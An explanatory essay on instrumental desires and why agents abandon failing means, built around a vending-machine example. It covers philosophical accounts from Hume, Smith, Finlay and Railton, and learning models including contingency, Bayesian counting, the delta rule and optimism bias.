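# Instrumental desires under negative feedback: why learning agents give up means that fail, and when they do not

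## What is an instrumental desire, and in what ways can a means fail?

A desire is instrumental when a person wants something because they expect it to bring about something else. For example, people want bus tickets to get somewhere and dental appointments to keep their teeth healthy. Because such a desire depends on an expectation, experience can give the person a reason to abandon it. Philosophers, psychologists and learning theorists have all studied what happens to the desire in that case.

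An intrinsic desire, by contrast, is a desire for something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that a desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Philosophers normally reserve the word "instrumental" for desires that are only instrumental. The entry also points out that some desires only look instrumental. For example, someone who wants to be tolerant may therefore want not to yell at a noisy drunk, but not yelling is an instance of tolerance, not a means to it.

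A thirsty person who wants a soda may therefore want to put coins into a vending machine. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* takes this example from Thomas Nagel, who remarked that it can seem mysterious how thirst gets anyone to put a coin in a slot. The person must also understand money and machines, and philosophers still disagree about how the thirst and the understanding combine. They agree, however, that both an end and a means-end belief are involved. The end is what the agent wants in the case at hand (here the soda), and the means-end belief is the belief that a given action brings the end about or makes it more likely. Finlay counts know-how as belief, so the person need not have any sentence about vending machines in mind.

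The soda is an end only in this example. We could also treat it as a means to getting rid of the thirst, and that will matter later.

### The pull of a means

How much should the person want to insert the coins? In a rational individual, other things equal, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the strength of an instrumental desire growing with two things: the strength of the desire behind it and the apparent usefulness of the means. A simple formula puts numbers on this and adds the cost:

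**pull of the means = [P(end given means) − P(end without means)] × value of the end − cost**

P stands for probability, and value and cost are measured on the same scale. Suppose the soda is worth 10 to the person, paying the coins has a cost of 3, and the machine delivers four times in five with coins and never without them. The pull is then (0.8 − 0) × 10 − 3 = 5, so the person has good reason to pay.

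Each term moves the result in its own way:

- If the success probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the pull falls to 2. At 0.3 it reaches zero.
- If sodas come without coins half the time, the bracket shrinks to 0.3 and the pull is again zero.
- If the person is less thirsty and values the soda at 5, the pull is 1.
- If the price doubles to 6, the pull is 2.

The formula multiplies the increase in the chance of success by the value of the end, so a means that helps only slightly can still be worth using if the end is valuable enough. A person may therefore keep putting coins into a bad machine just because they are very thirsty. If they are dying of thirst and the soda is worth 100 to them, inserting the coins is worthwhile as long as it raises their chance of a drink by more than 3 percentage points.

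The probabilities are the person's own estimates, so someone who doesn't know that a machine broke overnight wants to use it just as much as they did yesterday. The formula also assumes that the person is neutral about risk, which not every sensible person is.

### Why subtract what would have happened anyway

The second probability matters because an end can be likely after an action that does nothing to promote it. *Probabilizing the end* (Stegenga 2012) gives an example. Stegenga will very probably live past midnight, even if he drinks a great deal of whiskey and ends the evening in a barfight. It would be absurd to call the barfight a means to living past midnight, since he was already likely to do so and the fight, if anything, lowers his chances.

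So a means has to raise the probability of its end, and Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, argues that the more it does so, the stronger the reason to take it. He imagines a nuclear warhead in flight and an interceptor, already launched, with an even chance of stopping it. Firing a second interceptor would raise the chance of stopping the warhead to 0.75, while sending an electromagnetic pulse instead would raise it only to 0.7. Yet the pulse is more likely to be what stops the warhead (0.4 against 0.25), because the second interceptor matters only if the first one misses. Bedke would fire the second interceptor, which seems right because the end is to make the warhead harmless, by whatever device.

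The action must also cause the rise in probability. A boxer may twitch before every punch, so a punch is more likely to land given a twitch, but the twitch does not help it land. The bracketed term in the formula therefore stands for the difference the action makes, which may differ from the correlation between the action and the outcome.

Philosophers have proposed other measures of the rise. One is the probability of the end given the means minus the overall probability of the end, but the philosopher Niko Kolodny objected that this shrinks as the person becomes more likely to take the means. Stegenga prefers to divide how common the means is among those who reach the end by how common it is among those who do not. If 80% of people who lose weight exercise and 60% of those who do not lose weight also exercise, the ratio is about 1.3, and exercise is a minor means to losing weight. But the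 ratio also depends on how often people use the means. For the 0.8 machine, it is 6 for someone who puts coins in on half of all occasions and about 1.6 for someone who does so on nine occasions in ten. The difference between the probability of the end with the means and without it is 0.8 for both people. Unlike the ratio, this difference can also be multiplied by a value and compared with a cost.

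"Without the means" can refer to different baselines. Bedke compares each action with the worst the agent could do for the end, while the formula above compares inserting the coins with keeping them. Suppose the machine drops a free soda for six in ten people who just wait, and suppose the person could also unplug it and be sure of getting nothing. Compared with waiting, the coins have a pull of (0.8 − 0.6) × 10 − 3 = −1. Compared with unplugging the machine, the coins have a pull of 5 and waiting has a pull of 6. Waiting is better by 1 on either baseline, so the baseline changes the coins' pull but not the choice. The coins count as a means on both baselines because they raise the chance of a soda on both.

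Psychologists call the term in brackets the contingency between an action and an outcome, and write it ΔP. *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing* used a learning task in which ΔP was positive, zero or negative. Zero means the action makes no difference to the chance of reward, and a negative value means it makes the reward less likely, so the action has a negative pull even if it has no other drawback.

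### Four kinds of negative feedback

Negative feedback is experience showing that a means did worse than expected. It comes in four kinds, and each one changes a different term.

The most obvious is that the end does not come. The machine takes the coins and nothing drops. This lowers P(end given means).

A means can also fail because the end comes just as often without it. Suppose the person notices that the machine drops sodas for people who have paid nothing. This raises P(end without means). The change is easy to miss because the machine still gives sodas to people who pay. Only occasions without payment can reveal it, and someone who always pays has none of their own. The laboratory version is contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an animal that first learns to press a lever for food and then starts to receive the same food whether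 or not it presses.

An agent may also get the end and be disappointed, as when the soda is warm and flat and its value drops. Experimenters produce a similar change by outcome devaluation, for instance by letting an animal eat its fill of one food before the test. The philosopher Peter Railton holds that a desire contains expectations about its object and weakens when the experience falls short of them. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post on his view, describes someone who wants to try an exotic fruit, expecting a new and pleasant taste. It raises the worry that this desire is purely instrumental, since the person really wants the taste. Similarly, if the real end was refreshment, the flat soda is a means that failed to deliver it, and the disappointment is a failure of the first sort, one link further along the chain. Which description is right depends on where one stops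 the chain, and if the soda is taken as the end, the change counts as a change in value.

Finally, the end may come with an unexpected harm, such as an electric shock from the coin slot, which raises the cost of using the machine. A harm from drinking the soda, such as a stomach ache worth 5, occurs only when a soda arrives, so it adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the expected cost. Subtracting 5 from the value of the soda instead gives the same pull, 1, so either calculation works. But a shock is a reason to avoid this machine, while a stomach ache is a reason to avoid this soda wherever it comes from.

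### Losing interest in the means, or in the end

Walking past the machine looks the same whether a person has given up on the machine or stopped wanting soda. The numbers in the table are chosen so that every kind of feedback lowers the pull from 5 to −1. The last column gives the pull of a second machine that has the same price and works as the first one used to.

| What the person learns | Term that changes | Pull of this machine | Pull of a second, sound machine |
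|---|---|---|---|
| The soda seldom comes | P(end given means): 0.8 to 0.2 | −1 | 5 |
| The soda often comes without coins | P(end without means): 0 to 0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| The soda is poor | Value: 10 to 2.5 | −1 | −1 |
| The coin slot gives shocks | Cost: 3 to 9 | −1 | 5 |

An observer who watches only the first machine cannot tell which row applies. Watching a second machine helps, but it does not distinguish a person who gets sodas free from one who no longer wants them. To tell those two apart, the observer would have to end the free supply and see whether the person starts paying for sodas again. A fall in activity also does not always mean that one of these terms has changed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people do less to get the things they want when they are sleepy or feeling low, apparently without wanting them less.

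*Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* (Morris, Cyrzon and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that separates belief from value. The participants, 25 healthy adults and 25 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, pressed buttons to tilt a vending machine on a screen. Tilting it one way produced chocolates and the other way crackers, each with a probability of 0.2 per second. Then one of the snacks also began to drop, with the same probability, in seconds when the person did nothing. The contingency for that snack was now 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, while for the other it stayed at 0.2.

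A person who sat still would have collected snacks at the same rate as a person who pressed, so any preference between the buttons had to come from a judgement about which one still caused something, not from a difference in reward. The healthy adults pressed the pointless button less and rated it as less causal. The patients did not clearly distinguish between the buttons, although in an earlier stage they had learned which button was more rewarding as well as the healthy adults had.

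To change a snack's value without changing which button produced it, the experimenters showed a smaller group, 16 patients and 16 healthy adults, a four-minute film of one snack infested with cockroaches. For the next 30 seconds the participants could press the buttons but no snacks appeared, so they had to work out from memory which button led to the spoiled food. The patients' choices did not reflect the change in value until the snacks came back on screen. The groups were small, and most of the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, so the illness may not be the whole cause. But the design can distinguish a change in an outcome's value from a change in what produces it, regardless of who the patients were.

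### The puzzle of persistence

Feedback enters the formula through prediction errors and attributions. A prediction error is the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected, and standard learning rules use it to adjust the estimate. An attribution is the learner's judgement of what caused an outcome. For example, a person who blames a bent coin for the missing soda has little reason to think worse of the machine.

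An agent's desire to use a means should weaken if the means keeps failing, provided that the agent notices the failures and attributes them to the means. It can still be reasonable to persist after some failures. A machine that works four times in five will keep the coins and fail one time in five, so a single loss is no reason to leave. But if the machine is as reliable as the person thought, the probability of three losses in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so after three losses the person should doubt its reliability.

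Yet people and animals often carry on well past that point. Some have not taken in the evidence, others have explained it away, and others may fail to combine what they know with what they want. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome, and locates possible faults in the knowledge, the value or the combining. A person with a fault in the combining could have every term of the formula right and still insert the coins. Something like this may happen in obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* says that an agent guided by its goals should stop responding once the contingency has gone, and reports in its title that what these patients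 do can differ from what they know about an action.

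## Must the desire for a means disappear when the belief behind it does?

David Hume thought the desire must disappear. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, he claimed that once we see that an action will not get us what we want, we stop wanting to do it, at once and without a struggle.

Hume argued that a desire (his word is "passion") starts from the prospect of pleasure or pain, then spreads from the thing we want to whatever would bring it about. We need reasoning to find out what would. Reasoning directs the desire but gives it no force, since learning that one thing causes another does not move us if we care about neither. So when we learn that an action does not cause the thing we want, the desire no longer extends to the action, and "our passions yield to our reason without any opposition".

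In Hume's first example, he longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and stops when someone convinces him that it doesn't. In his second, he wants to perform certain actions as a means to some good, and when he finds out that the actions don't cause it, they "must become indifferent" to him. In the formula for the pull of a means, the fruit loses its value and the actions lose their effect on the probability of the end.

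Hume's word "indifferent" is exact only when the means is free. If the thirsty person becomes certain that the machine will never deliver, the pull of inserting the coins is (0 − 0) × 10 − 3 = −3, so they should want to keep their money. Belief in a means also comes in degrees, which Hume's wording leaves out. A few losses might only lower the person's estimate of the chance that the machine will deliver, and then they should still want to use it, but less.

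A bigger gap in the passage is that Hume doesn't discuss a person who knows the machine is dead and still wants to put coins in it, presumably because he thinks there could not be one. He calls a desire unreasonable only when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose a means that won't work because we misjudge causes and effects. Even then, he says, the fault is in the judgment. The person at the machine has misjudged nothing, so by Hume's standard they are not unreasonable.

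Finlay finds a similar "must" elsewhere in the *Treatise*, where Hume writes that the love of gain necessarily changes direction upon "the least reflection", because restraint satisfies it better than liberty does. Finlay remarks that Hume never explains why this change is necessary. Requiring reflection also allows exceptions. Someone could know that the machine doesn't work, not think about it, and walk up to it with a coin in their hand.

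### How one piece of news can undo a whole plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gives a modern version of Hume's claim in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. In his example, you want chocolate and can drive to a supermarket that has it. You need to get into the car, which means opening the door, which requires your keys, so you put them in your pocket. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. There is no longer any point in driving there, getting into the car or carrying the keys. You still want chocolate as much as before, so you order a chocolate pizza.

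The news affects every step because the chance of finding chocolate at the supermarket is a factor in each step's value. Suppose the chocolate is worth 10, each step leads to the next with probability 0.9, and taking the steps has no downside. Being at the supermarket is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and having the keys, which are four links away from the chocolate, is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. If the chance of finding chocolate at the supermarket falls to zero, every step is worth zero. If instead the car won't start, the keys and the open door become worthless, but being at the supermarket is still worth 9, so it makes sense to look for a bus. A failure removes the value of only the steps that come before it in the chain.

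Yudkowsky then describes an idealised decision-maker, which has a set of possible actions, a set of possible outcomes, a utility for each outcome (a number for how good it is) and a probability for each outcome given each action. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

**expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome given action) × utility of the outcome**

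The model has no term for the value of a means. Yudkowsky says that instrumental values reappear only when we fill in the causes between action and outcome. An agent can then save effort by noticing that one state, such as being in the car, usually leads to another, and aiming for the earlier state first. The value of being in the car comes entirely from the probabilities. So if utilities are fixed, a means can gain or lose value only when factual beliefs change. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, its value to you as a treatment would fall as your confidence in that belief rose.

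The condition that utilities stay fixed matters because it changes how we explain disappointment. In the flat soda example, a person with fixed utilities always gave flat soda a low utility and fizzy soda a high one, and has now learned that this machine sells flat soda. Their belief has changed, although we might naturally say that they now value the soda less. If we specify outcomes in enough detail, we can describe any disappointment as a change of belief.

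Real planners cannot redo the whole calculation before each step, so they store some of the results, and a stored value can go out of date. Yudkowsky borrows the programmers' term "leaky abstraction" for such a shortcut. For example, getting into the car is usually a good step towards the shop, but nobody would do it by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. This allows a desire to outlast the belief behind it, at least for a while, when someone has heard that the machine is dead but still acts on the stored value. Yudkowsky's impression is that people rarely lose track of their own everyday plans in this way, but he gives no data for it.

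### Three accounts of wanting a means

Whether a desire can outlast the belief behind it depends partly on what sort of thing the desire is. In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, Smith and Harcourt (2004) disagree about whether someone who wants an end must also want the means. Michael Smith argues that instrumental rationality is a matter of coherence between a person's ends and their means-end beliefs. Someone who wants a soda and believes that paying is the only way to get one, but has no desire to pay, is incoherent, rather like someone who accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Smith thinks the desire to pay is just the desire for soda and the belief about paying, suitably related, and not a further desire. They have to be suitably related because a person can have both and fail to put them together.

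On this view, the belief about paying is part of the desire to pay, so the desire disappears when the person accepts that the machine is broken, however incoherent they may be in other ways. If they still feel drawn to the coin slot, Smith has to attribute that to something else, such as habit or a new desire to pay for its own sake.

Edward Harcourt replies that the incoherence is an illusion, because Smith falsely assumes that if I want something, I must also want every property I know it has. I may want a soda, knowing that it will come in a red can and that I will have to pay for it, without wanting a red can or wanting to pay. Harcourt accepts that not wanting the means could still be irrational for some reason Smith has not found. But he thinks it clearly isn't when people want what they know they can't have. For example, someone who would love to have seen ancient Rome, and knows that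 this would take a time machine, is not irrational for not wanting one.

Harcourt's cases are convincing, but they are about idle wishes. The thirsty person could get a soda, and it would be odd if they wanted one, knew how to get it and felt no inclination to do so.

Finlay also denies that the desire to pay is a second desire alongside the thirst, but he leaves no room for a person who has the thirst and the belief and is not moved at all. He is answering philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who wrote that we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends and is not moved to take them. Finlay thinks that we can't, if wanting something involves motivation towards it, as his opponents accept. He argues in steps:

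- Many of the things people want are not things they can do. A parent wants their children to be happy, and "that my children are happy" is not an action.
- So motivation towards an end cannot always be motivation to do the end. It has to be motivation towards making the end come about.
- To believe that an action is a means to an end is to believe that it would make the end come about, or help to.
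- So a person with motivation towards an end already has motivation towards whatever they take to be a means to it.

If we asked Finlay at the machine what he was doing, he would more likely answer "getting a drink" than "inserting coins". Only the second description makes inserting the coins seem unconnected to his thirst. He takes wanting to be a mental activity, which ranges from keeping half an eye out for opportunities, through planning, to the exercise of will that any outward action involves. The outward action, such as inserting coins, is an effect of the wanting, not a part of it. When the person learns that the machine doesn't work, inserting coins is no longer a way of getting a drink, so they lose the motivation to do it. They still want the soda, and the wanting now consists in looking for another way to get one.

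Much of this depends on the premise that wanting essentially involves motivation. Finlay admits that his explanation fails if the premise is false. He defends the premise fairly briefly, mainly by saying that no rival theory seems right to him.

Peter Railton's chapter in Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017) starts from a lawyer. She gets her dream job at a leading New York firm, works extremely hard and becomes a partner ahead of schedule. Then she finds that she has learned that this isn't the life she wants after all. Railton takes her at her word. He thinks that she has learned something in her desires as well as in her beliefs, and he proposes that a desire has three parts:

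1. The person has some degree of positive feeling towards an idea, such as being a partner.
2. The feeling produces an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial, and a matching degree of motivation to bring it about.
3. The feeling tends to grow or shrink depending on whether experience meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation.

Railton gives belief the same structure, with confidence in place of positive feeling. If your watch becomes unreliable in hot countries, you come to rely on it less there without deciding to. He thinks desires adjust in much the same way, though he claims this only for core cases of desire.

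Railton knows the standard answer to the lawyer's story, and puts it in Hume's terms. On this answer, she wanted a satisfying life and falsely believed that a partnership would give her one. She chose a means insufficient for her end, and what she learned changed only her beliefs. Railton replies that Hume himself did not think that correcting beliefs was enough. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume describes people who are fully convinced that a distant good is better than a near one but still pursue the near one. Their belief about which is better is correct, but their desires are out of proportion to it.

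This is good evidence that Hume thought a desire could conflict with a belief about value, but weaker evidence that he thought so about desires for means. The convinced people in his example are choosing between two goods they want. He says that someone who wills an action only because they think it will cause something else becomes indifferent to it as soon as they discover their mistake. The two passages are consistent if desires for ends can conflict with our beliefs but desires for mere means cannot. Railton therefore needs more than Hume's authority to show that desires for means can conflict with our beliefs too.

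### What each account predicts

Suppose that the thirsty person accepts that the machine is dead.

| Account | What happens to the desire to pay | What to say of someone who still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | It goes at once, because the belief was part of it | Whatever moves them is no longer an instrumental desire to pay |
| Finlay | It goes at once, and the desire for soda remains | They do not quite believe it, or something other than the desire for soda moves them |
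| Railton | It weakens as experience disappoints it, perhaps over several tries | Their feeling about paying has not yet caught up |

Yudkowsky's idealised decision-maker belongs with Smith and Finlay here, and his real planner, who works from stored values, is closer to Railton's.

Knowing whether people give up suddenly or gradually doesn't help much in choosing between the accounts. A desire can weaken gradually even if it follows the belief exactly. If each lost coin lowers the person's estimate of the machine, from 0.8 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, the pull falls from 5 to 4 to 3. And Railton gives no rate of adjustment, so on his account a single bad enough experience could end a desire.

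A better test would hold the belief constant. Imagine two women who are equally sure that the machine is dead, one because she read a notice on it and the other because it has just taken five of her coins. If the desire depends only on the end and the belief, they should be equally unwilling to pay. On Railton's account, the woman who lost her coins might well be less drawn to the machine, because only she expected it to work and was disappointed. This prediction is tentative, because he also thinks that we learn what to want from other people's experience, which a notice reports. The experimenter would also have to rule out that she was just angry about the money. Still, a desire that regularly lags behind a settled belief would be hard for Smith or Finlay to explain, and experimenters have looked for something like this lag in animals.

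Finlay has two replies to the case of someone who goes on paying. First, he points out that a person can believe something and still hope it is false, so they may be trying their luck. In the running example, though, the chance of success would have to be above 0.3 to justify the cost, which is more than a faint hope. Second, he says that not everything that causes behaviour is motivation, so someone who drops in a coin out of habit is not a counterexample. He may well be right. But if he classifies every case of persistence as doubt, hope, some other desire or no desire at all, his claim is about what counts as wanting a means to an end, and it doesn't help us predict what a person will do after losing a third coin.

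Railton's three parts also predict what happens to the desire for the end. When a person puts coins in the machine, they expect a benefit, none comes, and their feeling towards paying weakens. But they have not had a soda, so they have not found out that sodas are worse than they thought, and their desire for soda should stay as it was. A flat soda should weaken that desire, because the soda itself is then the disappointment. This agrees with the distinction between losing interest in the means and losing interest in the end, and Railton gets it without treating either change as merely a change of belief.

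### Is a desire that depends on an expectation merely instrumental?

The philosopher Richard Chappell raised the worry about the exotic fruit in *Structures of Dynamic Desire*. He was writing about an earlier paper of Railton's, but the account there is similar enough that the worry applies to the lawyer too. If the lawyer wanted satisfaction all along, her case involves a desire for a means, and the standard answer is correct.

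Chappell distinguishes five ways in which a desire might be related to the expectation behind it. For the fruit and its taste they are:

- **Instrumental.** I want a new and pleasant taste, and the fruit is a means to it. Anything else with that taste would do as well.
- **Pure ultimate.** I want the fruit for itself and have no expectations beyond it. There is nothing here for experience to disappoint, so Railton's account does not apply.
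- **Conjunctive.** I want to eat this fruit and for it to taste good. No other fruit will do, and if this one tastes bad, my desire has failed.
- **Conditional.** I want the fruit on condition that it tastes good. If it tastes bad, the desire is cancelled, and it hasn't failed.
- **Contingent.** I want the fruit for its own sake, and I have what I wanted as soon as I get it, whatever it tastes like. But I am so made that a bad taste will cause me to stop wanting it.

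Chappell's best guess is that Railton means the contingent kind, with a person's ultimate desires keeping one another in check. In the comments on the post, he gives the example of wanting ice cream but getting a painful "brain-freeze" every time he eats it. Eventually he may come to dislike ice cream, and go on disliking it even after he learns how to avoid the pain. The pain caused the aversion, but he is now averse to ice cream itself.

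This suggests the best reply to the objection, which is that what regulates a desire need not be what the desire is for. Similarly, my belief that my watch is showing the correct time depends on its past accuracy, but isn't about its past accuracy. The lawyer might have wanted to be a partner, even though her enthusiasm depended all along on expecting to be happy as one.

We could test whether that is true of her by asking what she would have accepted instead. The partnership was a means if, at 25, she would have swapped it for any other career that promised as much satisfaction; a refusal would count against the instrumental reading. Railton's description helps to rule out two of the other readings. He says that she got what she desired and was still not satisfied, whereas a conjunctive desire would have gone unfulfilled and a conditional one would have lapsed. He also later calls her desire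 intrinsic. But she is fictional, so we cannot ask her, and a critic could still insist that people like her are really after satisfaction and would make the swap if they saw the choice clearly.

Railton's chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume gives some evidence against treating every desire as a desire for a means. It was once common to think that animals want food because it removes hunger, just as one might think that people want soda only to get rid of thirst. But the chapter cites a study in which experimenters kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube, and the dogs still wanted to eat when they saw food. Railton also draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between liking and wanting. Addicts can go on craving a drug that no longer gives them euphoria. If they wanted the drug only as a means to euphoria, the craving should have stopped when they noticed that the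 euphoria had.

The addicts support Railton's view that a desire has separable parts, but they are also a problem for him, because the third part fails in them: their disappointment does not weaken their craving. He reasonably treats addiction as a breakdown of the normal process, but this means he is describing how desires work when all goes well.

Chappell's objection doesn't affect the example of the coins in the machine. A means can come to be wanted for its own sake, but nobody thinks that people want to feed coins into machines for the sake of it. The objection still matters here because, if a feeling built up by experience can persist after the belief that went with it is corrected, as with the ice cream, then someone who once got a shock from the coin slot may keep avoiding the machine after watching an engineer repair it. That person is hard to fit into either Finlay's account or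 Yudkowsky's model of an idealised decision-maker.

### What does happen and what ought to happen

Hume's "must" can mean that the desire will in fact disappear or that it ought to. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. If half the participants in an experiment kept using a machine that no longer worked, that would refute the claim that the desire always disappears, but not the claim that it ought to.

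The accounts support different claims. On Smith's, the desire does disappear, because it cannot exist without the belief. His norm of coherence applies to people who have both the end and the belief. They ought to put the two together, and he can accept that many fail to. Finlay's account is about what wanting is. In his view, people who want an end and come to want a means to it are not following a norm, and it would be pointless to tell them that they ought to do what they cannot fail to do. Railton makes a causal claim, that desires tend to adjust, and a normative one, that some ways of adjusting are better than others. He thinks a desire can go wrong because the feeling is out of proportion to the real value of the thing, or because the motivation no longer depends on the feeling, as in addiction.

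The causal claim can be true of a person when the normative one is not. Someone who is feeling low may lose all interest in the machine after a single loss, even though they should still want to use it, since a machine that works four times in five will sometimes fail.

We can also split the normative claim in two. A person's belief about the machine should follow the evidence, and their desire to use it should follow that belief. Someone who has lost ten coins and blames each loss on a bent coin wants to try again, which makes sense given what they believe. Any mistake they have made is in the belief. Someone who agrees that the machine is dead and pays anyway has made no mistake about the machine, but their action doesn't fit their belief. Both people keep putting in coins, but only the first will stop if we show them that the coins were fine.

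The second person's fault is more serious if they intend to pay than if they merely want to. Harcourt doubts that norms about means apply to mere desires. Finlay doubts that there is any such norm, but says that if there is one, it concerns what people intend. For example, Finlay may want a soda but reasonably decline to buy one because his only coins are commemorative quarters that he prizes. By the same reasoning, a leftover desire to pay a broken machine is harmless until the person intends to act on it.

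## How does failure lower the value of a means, step by step?

The soda is worth 10 to the thirsty person and the coins cost 3, so they should stop paying once they think the machine has less than a 0.3 chance of delivering. How many failures that takes depends on how they learn. Researchers commonly model the learner as either counting successes and failures or correcting the old estimate by a fraction of each error. The calculations below assume that the person blames the machine for every loss, although a bent coin or a power cut could also be the cause.

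### Counting successes and failures

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, meaning what they believe before the new evidence comes in, and revises it by the rules of probability. When every try either succeeds or fails, the usual prior is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, which work like counts of past successes and failures:

**estimated success probability = a / (a + b)**

Each new success adds 1 to a, and each new failure adds 1 to b.

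Suppose three people all put the machine's success probability at 0.8. The first has only a hunch, Beta(0.8, 0.2), which carries as much weight as a single try. The second has Beta(8, 2), worth ten tries, and the third has Beta(80, 20), worth a hundred. Then the machine breaks. After n failures in a row, a person who started with Beta(a, b) estimates the success probability at a / (a + b + n).

| Prior | After the first failure | Last estimate at which they still pay | Estimate at which they stop |
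|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.8/2 = 0.40 | 0.8/2 = 0.40, after 1 failure | 0.8/3 = 0.267, after 2 failures |
| Beta(8, 2) | 8/11 = 0.727 | 8/26 = 0.308, after 16 failures | 8/27 = 0.296, after 17 failures |
| Beta(80, 20) | 80/101 = 0.792 | 80/266 = 0.3008, after 166 failures | 80/267 = 0.2996, after 167 failures |

Before the first failure, all three people would have put the machine's reliability at 0.8, and the pull of paying was 5 for each of them. But persistence depends on how much evidence supports a belief as well as on how strong the belief is. Someone who starts at 0.8 should stop after about 1.67 failures for every try's worth of earlier evidence. So the third person could still be paying after 50 losses without being irrational or unusually thirsty.

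It would still be absurd to lose 167 coins in a row. A machine that works four times in five will fail ten times in a row only about once in ten million sets of ten tries. The Beta calculation assumes that the machine's success probability never changes, so it treats 80 old successes as evidence about the machine today. But a long good record is a reason to persist only to the extent that the machine hasn't changed. Suppose the third person instead allows a 1% chance that the machine died overnight, and otherwise expects it to work 80% of the time. A loss is five times as likely from a dead machine as from a working one, so each loss multiplies the odds that it is dead by five. After three losses, the chance that it is dead is about 56%, and the estimated chance of a soda is 0.35. After four losses, these become 86% and 0.11, and the person leaves.

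### Correcting the estimate by a fraction of the error

The other method needs no counts. After each try, the learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards what happened:

**new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)**

The outcome is 1 if a soda drops and 0 if it doesn't. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Psychologists call this update the delta rule or the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

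With a learning rate of 0.2, the first lost coin produces an error of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the estimate falls by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, to 0.64. The next four losses lower it to 0.51, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, so the person stops after the fifth. The steps get smaller because each failure is less surprising than the last. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate is still 0.302 after 19 losses, and the person stops after the 20th, when it falls to 0.287.

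This learner stores a single number and has no record of how many tries went into it. With a rate of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.8, they leave after five straight losses whether they have used the machine ten times or ten thousand. They therefore abandon a broken machine sooner than the third Bayesian, but a sound machine can mislead them. If it works four times in five, their estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.06 for someone with a rate of 0.05. If a run of bad luck makes them leave, they stop seeing outcomes that could correct the mistake, which is one reason to try the machine again now and then.

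Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, shows that Bayesian counting is itself a prediction-error rule, with a learning rate that shrinks with each try. For a learner who starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every success probability as equally likely, the rate after t tries is 1/(t + 3), so it is 1/3 on the first try and 1/4 on the second. For any Beta prior, the rate is 1/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the current counts. The three people in the table learn from their first failure at rates of 1/2, 1/11 and 1/101, which is why the first person's estimate halves and the third person's hardly changes. Each person would have learned from a success at the same rate.

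### Unequal rates for good and bad news

A learner could also use one rate for pleasant surprises and another for unpleasant ones. Suppose the person corrects their estimate by 0.2 of the error when a soda drops, but by only 0.05 of it when none does. If the machine breaks, they will leave after 20 failures instead of the 5 it would take at a rate of 0.2.

The effect on a bad machine that sometimes works is worse, because it doesn't wear off with experience. Suppose the machine delivers one time in five, so that the true pull of paying is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1. With equal rates, the person's estimate would settle around 0.2 and they would leave. With unequal rates, it settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

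**0.2 × 0.2 × (1 − estimate) = 0.8 × 0.05 × estimate**

This gives an estimate of 0.5 and an apparent pull of 2, so the person can keep paying for a long time while losing 1 per try on average. If we swap the two learning rates, a machine that works half the time comes to seem like one that works one time in five, and the person gives up something worth 2. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes similar results from earlier work, in which people who learned more from bad news avoided risky options and those who learned more from good news sought them out.

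Many experiments suggest that people learn more from good news than from bad, at least about options they have chosen. Most use a two-armed bandit task, in which the participant repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payout probabilities. The researchers then find the learning rates that best reproduce the participant's choices. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found a higher learning rate for positive errors than for negative ones when people saw what their chosen option paid. Some participants also saw what the other option would have paid, and they learned more from that option's failures than from its successes. In both cases people gave more weight to news that confirmed their choice. The more biased participants adjusted less well when the experimenters switched which option was better.

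Across four experiments, *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* found the bias when people chose freely but not when the experimenters chose for them. By that logic, someone who picked the machine would be slower to give up on it than someone whose boss sent them there. Outside bandit tasks, *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging* found that people adjusted their behaviour more when their surroundings became richer in rewards than when they became poorer. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argue that the asymmetry appears across contexts and species and makes learners over-optimistic about rewards.

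### Do people really learn less from failure?

These studies infer learning rates from choices, but choices have other causes, such as perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their outcomes. If a person keeps choosing an option after it fails, a model without perseveration can fit this only by assigning a low learning rate to bad outcomes. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reanalysed nine experiments with 363 participants and found that adding perseveration to the model shrank the bias but did not remove it.

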